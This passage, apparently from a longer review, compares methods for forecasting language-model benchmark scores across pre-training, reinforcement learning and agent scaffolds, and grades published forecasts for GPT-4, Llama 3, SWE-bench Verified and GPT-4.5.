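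The omitted HLE results matter more for safety. All six Qwen2.5 models scored between 2% and 3.3%, and the largest did worse than four of the five smaller ones. A lab whose models all score near zero needs to know how often a method predicts a rise that doesn't happen. The main results mostly cover model families whose scores did rise, so they give little idea of this false-alarm rate.

#### Why some hints carry no information

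Making a test easier with hints can improve forecasts only if the hints help better models more than weaker ones. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues simulated giving models the correct answer with probability H. At H = 0.3, every model that scores zero unaided scores 30%, no matter how close it is to solving the problems. The researchers proved that no forecasting formula can extract more information from these hinted scores than from the original zeros.

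They also tested the two-step method on Delphi. The first step works even when scores are near zero, but the second, which converts probability into a score, has to be fitted on models that score above zero. Without such models, the forecasts were essentially zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Marin had solved this by fitting the second step on stronger models from other developers, but a lab training the strongest model in the world can't get stronger models from others. Even with other developers' models, the forecasts were poor, because the target was near the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in the predicted probability became a large error in the score.

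Hinting instead needs worked solutions, which already exist for mathematics problems. People would have to write them for tasks that require a dangerous ability no model has yet shown. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test hinting on safety evaluations.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Two other experiments follow a single model through training instead of comparing models of different sizes, so their forecasts have a shorter lead time than those above.

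*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a small neural network to predict benchmark scores, using records of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the model's probabilities for individual words in a sample of text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points. A logistic curve, the usual S-shaped way of converting loss into a score, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true loss at each later stage, which a lab would have to forecast in practice.

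About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network that follows earlier scores, and the other 10% from the word probabilities. The network also did well on models unlike those it was trained on, including some with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different kind of architecture. On these unfamiliar models, the logistic curve's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones. The network gave ranges as well as single forecasts, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so a lab could rely on them almost as stated.

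The network's skill varied widely between tasks. On HellaSwag its error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for always predicting the average score from earlier runs, which gives a skill of 0.92. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the errors were 5.3 and 7.0, which gives a skill of 0.25. All 66 tasks involve choosing among given answers, so the result may not extend to tests in which a model writes its own answers.

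Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extrapolated further in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, using copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, saved during training. They ran each copy over solutions written by a stronger model and measured how well it predicted each token, for example how often the next token was among its top five predictions. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gave 80 candidate predictors. For each benchmark, they chose the predictor that extrapolated best within the early part of training and used it to predict the score at the end, about 18 times further on.

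The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, against 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. But the new predictors were the most accurate on only five of the ten:

| Benchmark | Error with token measures | Error with loss | Error with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

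ARC Easy and OpenBookQA are both sets of school science questions. Patel and colleagues describe their method as comparable to the others even where it does worse, which is hard to reconcile with misses of 5 and 7 points where a simpler curve was almost exact. Near-perfect predictions on single benchmarks are also weak evidence for any of the methods, because each is checked against one final score, which a curve can match by luck. The method does look better on average, mainly because it avoids the largest errors, but one training run is limited evidence for that.

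Labs often only need to know which of two options will do better, which can be easier than predicting a score. Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to compare 25 collections of training text. For more than 85% of pairs, they correctly predicted which collection would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train that model. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, the network correctly identified the better of two partly finished runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve.

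### Why the results disagree

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) casts the most doubt on predicting a large model's scores from smaller ones. It re-examined 46 tasks from earlier scaling experiments. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved along a smooth, simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores stayed flat, jumped, got worse, changed direction or were too noisy to show a trend.

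This is a count of how many tasks fit a particular kind of law, and not an average forecasting error, so it cannot go in the same column as the other results:

| Study | Forecast target | Compute gap | Benchmarks | Error (points) | Comparator's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Larger models | Up to 6.7 times | 12 | 2.0 | 2.5 (flexible curve) |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi | Largest model | 1,000 times | GSM-8K | Under 3 | 13 (standard law) |
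| van Adrichem and colleagues, all reported pairs | Largest model in each family | Varies | GSM-8K, AIME, HLE | 4.3 (median) | 21 (standard law) |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Rest of the same run | Up to 5 times | 66 | 2.0 | 3.6 (logistic curve) |
| Patel and colleagues | End of the same run | 18 times | 10 | 2.4 | 5.5 (compute), 5.9 (loss) |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from which tasks the researchers chose and what they counted as predictable. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and models trained on the relevant kinds of text. Lourie and colleagues used a wider set of tasks without filtering it. They also required a close fit to a simple law, so they counted a task with a sudden but S-shaped rise as irregular, although a more flexible method might predict it. Lourie and both colleagues later worked on *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which attributes the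 poor record of earlier laws to their rigid formulas.

Prediction is also harder when the compute gap is larger. When a model has 5 or 7 times the compute of the models used for the fit, its score will often be near theirs, and several methods can do well. Over a thousandfold gap, two curves that fit the small models equally well may differ by tens of points. An error of 3 points on Delphi is therefore a much better result than an error of 2 points in the Apple experiments, at least as a test of extrapolation.

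The standard law works well in one study and fails badly in another because the studies treated scores near zero differently. Krajewski and colleagues removed these scores before fitting the law, while van Adrichem and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on which small models mostly score near zero. A low average error on the first study's benchmarks therefore doesn't show that the law will be accurate on benchmarks like the second's.

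The hardest problem for a lab is predicting scores when the training recipe changes, and labs often change their data and methods between generations. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on ordinary web text, their models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics, though scores on general questions still followed the formula. Their main recipe devoted 10% of the data to mathematical reasoning. Judging from the published errors, the held-out models trained on that recipe scored about 58% on GSM-8K, more than twice the score of the largest Delphi model, with less than half its compute. The two teams tested their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that compute alone is a poor predictor of scores when recipes differ.

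Smaller differences can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in two sets of experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer options. On BoolQ, one set showed a trend and the other did not, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The text used to measure loss even changed which of two training collections seemed better for a question-answering task. One seemed better when loss was measured on web pages, and the other when it was measured on computer code.

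Loss predicts scores better when the training data stay the same. Du and colleagues found this for models of different sizes, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research with small models, reports that it also holds across architectures and methods of splitting text into tokens. A lab that changes its data therefore needs to train new small models on the new mixture before it can trust the old curve.

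### What a backtest cannot show

Researchers running a backtest can see the outcome before they settle on a method. Suppose a team tries ten formulas, each with a 20% chance of landing within 3 points of the held-out score by luck. If the formulas' errors are independent, the chance that at least one lands that close is 89%. Researchers will also look for faults in a method after a bad forecast, but usually not after a good one.

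The researchers are fairly open about choices they made after seeing their data. Krajewski and colleagues picked their formula after noticing a roughly straight line in their data. van Adrichem and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5, some of the hints used in logit mixing helped small models more than large ones. Rescaling the teacher's scores cut the error from 6.4 points to 4.8, but they presented this as a possible fix and kept it out of their main method because they had chosen it after seeing the problem.

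Some designs leave less room for hindsight. The neural network was tested on model families absent from its training data and on 13 randomly chosen tasks withheld from its training, which was a stronger check than testing it on new runs of models already in that data. Patel and colleagues chose their predictors by a rule that used only early training data, though they did not check how much the rule's details affected the results. In both cases the researchers could still have revised the whole design after seeing how it performed.

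Fresh data would be the best remedy, but few suitable ladders are public. Of the five model families in the hinting experiments, only Delphi was built as a ladder with one recipe. Lourie and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* all used the same public collection of training runs for some of their results, so their findings are not fully independent.

A backtest also uses an existing benchmark and a finished training recipe, and a lab forecasting its next model may have neither. The lab might predict a mathematics score correctly but miss a new ability it has no test for. The largest model in these experiments with a known compute budget used 10²³ FLOPs, roughly a thousandth of the compute in the biggest current runs. The Apple and Delphi ladders both cover only pre-training.

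Marin registered its loss forecast for the largest Delphi model in advance, but the hinted forecast of that model's GSM-8K score came months after the model was finished. The researchers would have stronger evidence for their method if they fixed the hints, the formula and the choice of small models now, and then predicted the score of a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

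## Forecasting through post-training, reinforcement learning and agent tools

The ladder experiments predict a model's score at the end of pre-training. Post-training and tools can then change that score by far more than the prediction error.

Fine-tuning alone can make two copies of the same model score very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) reports an extreme case in which one fine-tuned version of a small Llama model scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next best version scored 8%. The high scorer may have been trained on the test questions, but Zhang and colleagues did not try to establish whether it was.

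Technical details of reinforcement learning also affect the maximum score a model can reach. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that computing a model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised its estimated maximum score from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for longer also raised the maximum but slowed progress at first, so a lab that compared only short trial runs could choose the wrong setting.

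Tools can make an even larger difference. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the model's fix has to pass hidden tests. The model solved about 33% of the problems with a simple scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%.

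Even a finished model therefore has no single score to forecast. A forecaster has to predict both what the lab will build and how much effort testers will have put into elicitation by the test date.

### The best score a compute budget can buy

Zhang and colleagues avoid predicting any particular model's score. They estimate how well a developer can do with a given amount of pre-training compute and the post-training methods of the day. They took about 5,000 models from public leaderboards, tested another 2,400 themselves, and fitted this curve for each of six benchmarks:

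q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of pre-training compute, σ is the S-shaped curve used in the hinting experiments, and q is the score that 98% of post-trained models should not exceed. The constant y₀ sets the bottom of the curve, L sets how far it rises, and a and β set its position and steepness. The curve tracks the 98th percentile rather than the best score because the best score tends to rise as more people submit models, and a single model trained on the answers can set it. Fitting penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

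For 10²⁴ FLOPs, the curves give scores of 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves on one period and tested them on the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A curve drawn at 100% everywhere would also fall within that margin, so the loss used for fitting is a better test, because it also penalises curves that are too high. On new models this loss averaged 0.0049, compared with 0.0062 for a flat line that ignores compute, a skill of about 0.2.

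The boundary moved most in mathematics, where more new models than expected beat the old curve. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval. When Zhang and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries mostly held outside mathematics. In mathematics, the boundary had risen mainly for models with a lot of pre-training compute. In a separate estimate based on model size, the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this rise may come from training small models on more text.

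Developers have also used a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the method seems least reliable for the skills labs are working hardest to improve. The period tests covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so a lab training the largest model yet would have to extend the curve beyond the range anyone has checked.

### Six forecasts of agent performance

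Pimpale and colleagues forecast the benchmark scores of the best available models from either training compute or release date. Two of their methods predict the score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. One measure is Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, a statistical summary of a model's results on many benchmarks.

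They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, always fitting on earlier models and predicting later ones. These are the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably did well because it reflects better training methods as well as growing compute. Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, the second most accurate method, for their real forecasts. They chose it because labs rarely publish compute and nearly all leading models have an Elo rating. The backtest included few leading models, and some of its test periods lasted only two months, so it offers little support for a forecast almost a year ahead.

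The paper gives two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast assumed the researchers' own simple scaffold, with two command shells and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards. The introduction gives 55% for low elicitation and 85% for high elicitation, while the abstract gives 54% and 87%.

The best published score in January 2026 was 80.9%. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* attributes it to Claude Opus 4.5 and dates it to November 2025, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the same figure. The closest match for low elicitation is a leaderboard that gives every model only a command shell and a basic loop. Claude Opus 4.5 led it with 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026).

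Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when scores would reach 90%. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026, before its general release. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with a simple scaffold, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High elicitation, January 2026 | 85–87% | 80.9% | 4–6 points too high |
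| Low elicitation, January 2026 | 54–55% | 76.8% | 22–23 points too low |
| High elicitation reaches 90% | March 2026 | By April 2026 | About a month at most |
| Low elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 | At least 16 months too late |

The forecast was good for high elicitation but poor for low elicitation. Compared with a baseline that assumes no change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores, its skill is about 0.7 for high elicitation and 0.5 for low, though that baseline is easy to beat.

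Most of the low forecast's error came from assuming that better scaffolds would keep their advantage. Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 30 points or more between scores with simple scaffolds and scores with better ones, but the gap was about 4. They had warned that their method did not account for models that reason at length before answering, and the leading entry on the simple leaderboard used a high reasoning setting. Models trained to reason and use tools probably now do much of what elaborate scaffolds did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the error may also come from differences between the two simple scaffolds, such as how long they let a model work on each problem.

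Faults in the benchmark make the forecasts harder to grade. OpenAI examined 27.6% of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems) had tests that reject correct solutions. If models could never pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the high-elicitation forecast. Models later scored above 90%, so they do pass many of them, but OpenAI also raised the problem of solutions leaking into training data, so the later gains may overstate how much the models improved.

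### Elicitation keeps changing

Scaffolds still matter, though less than they did in early 2025. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, an aggregator of published results, lists several models under three scaffolds in February 2026:

| Model | SWE-Agent | MiniSWE-Agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
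| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gets nearly the same score under all three, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 varies by almost 8 points and falls behind MiniMax-M2.1 under one of them. Scores also depend on the computer, and gu-log cites Anthropic research in which changing the size of the virtual machine moved them by 6 points. Testers also improve their methods over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so a trend line that crosses that date reflects both better models and better testing.

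A lab can remove much of this uncertainty by specifying the scaffold, reasoning budget and time limit in the forecast. That makes the forecast easier to grade but less useful for safety, because an attacker can use a better scaffold. For a dangerous ability, the lab would also need to forecast what a determined user could get the model to do, including with tools that don't exist yet.

### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

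The methods so far need benchmarks on which existing models already score above chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when an emergent capability would appear, and found that fine-tuning on examples of the task makes it appear in weaker models. More examples make it appear earlier. A lab can measure this shift with different numbers of examples, then extrapolate to the point at which the capability should appear with almost no examples.

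They modelled the pre-training loss at which the ability appears as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples already in the prompt. They fitted the formula on versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, which scored near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

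On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. Leaving out the more advanced small models showed how early the method would have worked. It needed about a quarter of the first successful model's compute to predict the ability on MMLU and GSM-8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. On GSM-8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, which suggests some of these results depend on noise.

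An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in compute. On the invented loss curve used earlier, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 raised the compute needed sixfold. On a similar curve, a prediction could count as a success and still misjudge the compute needed by more than the method's fourfold lead.

Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, but the series had no model of that size to test the prediction. They caution that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. The later hinting method forecast much further ahead on one series of models and needs no fine-tuning.

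### Predicting what reinforcement learning will add

A lab might also want to predict the result of reinforcement learning from the model it starts with. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could afford to repeat the whole process many times. They pre-trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, they derived this formula:

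score = f(pre-training loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and f is a fitted curve. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it was larger for models trained on more games.

At the largest amounts of reinforcement learning, ranking the models by pre-training loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score (a correlation of 0.99). Loss was a weaker guide to scores just before reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematics. The formula predicted each chess run well when fitted to the others, but it used the model's actual pre-training loss. A lab forecasting before pre-training would have to predict the loss too, and would need earlier runs that used the same recipe.

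Average loss may not show whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a particular new skill. The model learns from attempts that earn a reward, so it needs to succeed occasionally by itself. A batch of 16 attempts has a 97% chance of containing a success if the model solves the problem once in five attempts, but only a 0.016% chance if it solves it once in 100,000.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring how often a model produces a complete solution when given many attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when asked for that step alone, before reinforcement learning starts. In tests on synthetic tasks with three small language models, some models could do every step reliably but did not improve during reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on how to combine the steps, reinforcement learning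 produced large gains.

This complicates the earlier idea of forecasting success on a long task from success on its steps. A lab that sees high scores on every step might wrongly expect reinforcement learning to combine them. It could also see complete failure and expect no progress, only for the model to improve after the lab adds a few worked examples. Qu's tests are too small to show how often either error would occur with a leading model.

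### Extending a reinforcement-learning curve

Once reinforcement learning is under way, a lab can forecast the rest of the run from its early results. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate the model approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the pass rate rises.

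The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to results from the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to results from the first 16,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict results up to 45,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 2 points of one another.

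These results are impressive for a part of training that had no established scaling law, but the forecasts are narrow. The curve applies to one model and one set of training data. Khatri and colleagues tested it mainly on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems from the same collection as the training data. It worked only for training methods that remained stable, and most of the predictions reached only about twice as far as the data used to fit them.

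Shorter runs may not reveal the ceiling at all. In this invented example, two models start at 20% and have very different ceilings:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 66.8% |

A lab with results only up to 10,000 hours could not tell which curve its results followed, because ordinary measurement error is larger than the difference between the curves. Shen and colleagues used a straight line on a logarithmic scale because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling.

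Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the saturating curve with such a line in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. Both matched the early data almost perfectly. In the continued runs, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the saturating curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

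Abilities outside the subject being trained are even harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and the models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

### What a lab can use, and when

| Method | What the lab needs | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute boundary | Planned compute and other models' scores | Before training |
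| Release date and Elo | Planned release date, other models' ratings and scores | Before training |
| Fine-tuning small models | Small models trained on the same data, examples of the task | Before training the large model |
| Formula based on pre-training loss | Earlier reinforcement-learning runs with the same recipe | Before training, if the lab also forecasts the loss |
| Repeated attempts and tests of single steps | The pre-trained model | Before reinforcement learning |
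| Reinforcement-learning curve | Often about half of the run | During reinforcement learning |

Fitting a reinforcement-learning curve is the most closely checked forecasting method, but also the last to become available. Khatri and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Halfway through that stage, the model had already used about 98% of its total compute. A forecast made at the halfway point would come earlier, relative to total compute, in models that devote a larger share to reinforcement learning, as OpenAI and xAI have moved towards doing. A lab could also fit a curve on a smaller model first, but it can't assume that the larger model will have the same performance ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the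 smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

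## Predictions that labs published alongside their models

A lab that forecasts the score of a model it is still training cannot adjust its method to fit the answer, as researchers can in a backtest. Very few developers have published both such a forecast and the result for a flagship model. OpenAI's 2023 forecasts for GPT-4 are still the most detailed, but they omit most of the numbers an outsider would need to grade them.

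### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It chose loss because other measures tend to fluctuate more as compute changes. Staff made the forecast shortly after training began, using a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

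OpenAI published this result as a graph, with compute rescaled so that GPT-4's equals 1. It withheld the actual compute figure, the model's size and its training data, citing competition and safety. Readers can see that GPT-4 lies on the curve, but they can't refit it or calculate how far off a simpler rule would have been.

The forecast was also partly a test of OpenAI's engineering. A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI built training software that was meant to behave predictably at every scale. It then checked this by comparing the final run with the forecast. A loss well above the forecast would have suggested a fault. The process probably deserves as much credit for making the run predictable as for the forecast itself.

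The second forecast was of how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. OpenAI used this formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The formula resembles the one Krajewski and colleagues later used, but it takes the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging.

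Suppose a model with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute has a typical pass rate of 5%, and one with a thousandth has 15%. The left side of the formula falls from 3.00 to 1.90, so a hundredfold increase in compute shrinks it to 63% of its earlier value. GPT-4 has a thousand times more compute than the second model, so the formula gives 0.96, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 38%.

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging logarithms. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its geometric mean is 30%, while its ordinary average is 50%. Hard problems count for a lot under this measure, since going from 1% to 2% on one problem matters as much as going from 50% to 100% on another. OpenAI's forecast was therefore of a different quantity from GPT-4's headline HumanEval score, which was 67.0%.

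Like Krajewski and colleagues' formula, this one cannot handle zeros, so every model in the fit has to solve every problem at least once. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plotted the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The main miss was on the easiest group. OpenAI guessed that the formula holds for all the problems in HumanEval, but it could not test this on problems that small models never solve, which are the ones needed to tell whether the method can anticipate an emergent capability.

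OpenAI says it registered the HumanEval forecasts before training finished, but it did not give a date or say where. The public first saw them in March 2023, about seven months after training ended. The forecasts are good evidence that the method works if readers trust OpenAI's account of the timing.

OpenAI also gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI could forecast loss and performance on many coding problems well because small models gave it a usable trend. It reported no forecast for Hindsight Neglect, where anyone who extrapolated from earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do badly.

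### An outsider's forecast of the same model

About a month before GPT-4's release, an independent forecaster predicted from published research that the model would score 79.4% on MMLU. OpenAI reported 86.4%. The forecaster had estimated GPT-4's training compute, used that to estimate its loss, and converted the loss into a score with a straight line fitted to earlier models.

An error of 7 points looks good or mediocre depending on the comparator. The prediction's skill is 0.84 relative to a forecast of no change from GPT-3's score of 43.9%. It is only 0.38 relative to the best published score at the time, 75.2%, from a fine-tuned version of PaLM. The forecast also implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the 13.6% it actually got wrong.

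Inside information might have removed much of this error. The forecaster assumed about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later estimated about four times as much. The predicted loss was 1.87, while GPT-4's actual score corresponds to a loss of about 1.85 on a line fitted to the same earlier models. A difference of about 0.02 in loss therefore corresponded to 7 points on the test, and underestimating compute fourfold could easily produce a difference that small. The forecaster also expected a text-only model, but GPT-4 accepts images too, a mistake that anyone working on the project could have corrected without a scaling law.

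This evidence doesn't show how much OpenAI's process added beyond its information. OpenAI published no forecast of MMLU and the outsider made none of HumanEval, so their accuracy can't be compared on the same benchmark. OpenAI also made its forecast while GPT-4 was training, whereas the outsider made theirs about six months after training had ended, when OpenAI could have tested the model. However, the outsider's data came mostly from 2020 and 2021, and in hindsight the outsider thought the same prediction would have been possible in early 2021 with little loss of accuracy.

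A better comparison would have been a guess by an OpenAI employee who knew the compute figure and the planned features but had not seen any small-model results.

### Llama 3 and DeepSeek

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's Llama Team forecast the performance of its 405-billion-parameter flagship model on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The team trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs each. The flagship used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times as many as the largest of these.

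The team used the two-step method. It fitted the first step on the small models alone, and the S-shaped curve in the second step on both the small models and the older, larger Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly below the flagship model's actual score.

This success is more useful than an accurate loss forecast because it concerns a recognisable task. It also seems to conflict with the experiments of Krajewski and colleagues, in which the second step magnified errors from the first. The results may differ because of where the target score falls on the curve. After post-training, the flagship scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge. On a simple S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, a small error in the first step changes the score about eight times less at 97% than at 50%. If the pre-trained model also scored near the top, a first-step error that could have shifted the score by many points on a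 harder benchmark would have had little effect on this one.

The Llama 2 models also helped by showing what the upper part of the curve looked like. Most labs can use an earlier generation of their own models this way, but only to forecast abilities that generation already had.

Meta wrote that its analysis "enables" predictions before pre-training begins, but that statement does not give the date of the forecast. The team showed a result only for ARC Challenge, although it describes the method as one for benchmarks in general.

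Meta used its scaling experiments to plan an expensive training run. It estimated from them that a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, would make the best use of the compute budget, and it trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The team also found that performance became less sensitive to the exact balance between model size and data as compute grew, so the forecast did not have to be precise to be useful.

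In another experiment, Meta ended the training of an 8-billion-parameter model with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM-8K and MATH, which raised its scores on them by 24.0% and 6.4%. The same treatment made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, and the team suggested that a model this strong did not need the practice. A lab that had tried this only on the small model could have wrongly forecast a large gain for the larger one.

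The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a similar result in its first paper on large language models, also from 2024. A curve fitted to small training runs accurately predicted the loss (error in predicting unseen text) of models trained with about 1,000 times more compute. As with OpenAI's loss forecast, this result does not show that the lab could have predicted any particular skill.

### GPT-4.5 and Behemoth

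Scaling may not always go to plan, even though these forecasts succeeded. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion during development, is the best-known large model that disappointed people, but it is not clear that any forecast failed.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) contains no numerical prediction of loss or of any benchmark score. The closest it comes is the general statement that every new order of magnitude of compute brings "novel capabilities". On the same day, in the model's system card (a document about its safety testing), OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 did not introduce "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with the company's reasoning models. Both statements can be true, since the model was clearly better than GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it built on:

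| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

A month earlier, OpenAI had released o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason before answering. GPT-4.5 beat it on the knowledge test but was far behind on mathematics and software. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, according to the price comparison in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from OpenAI's talk about training the model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* called it "expensive, slow, and outdated".

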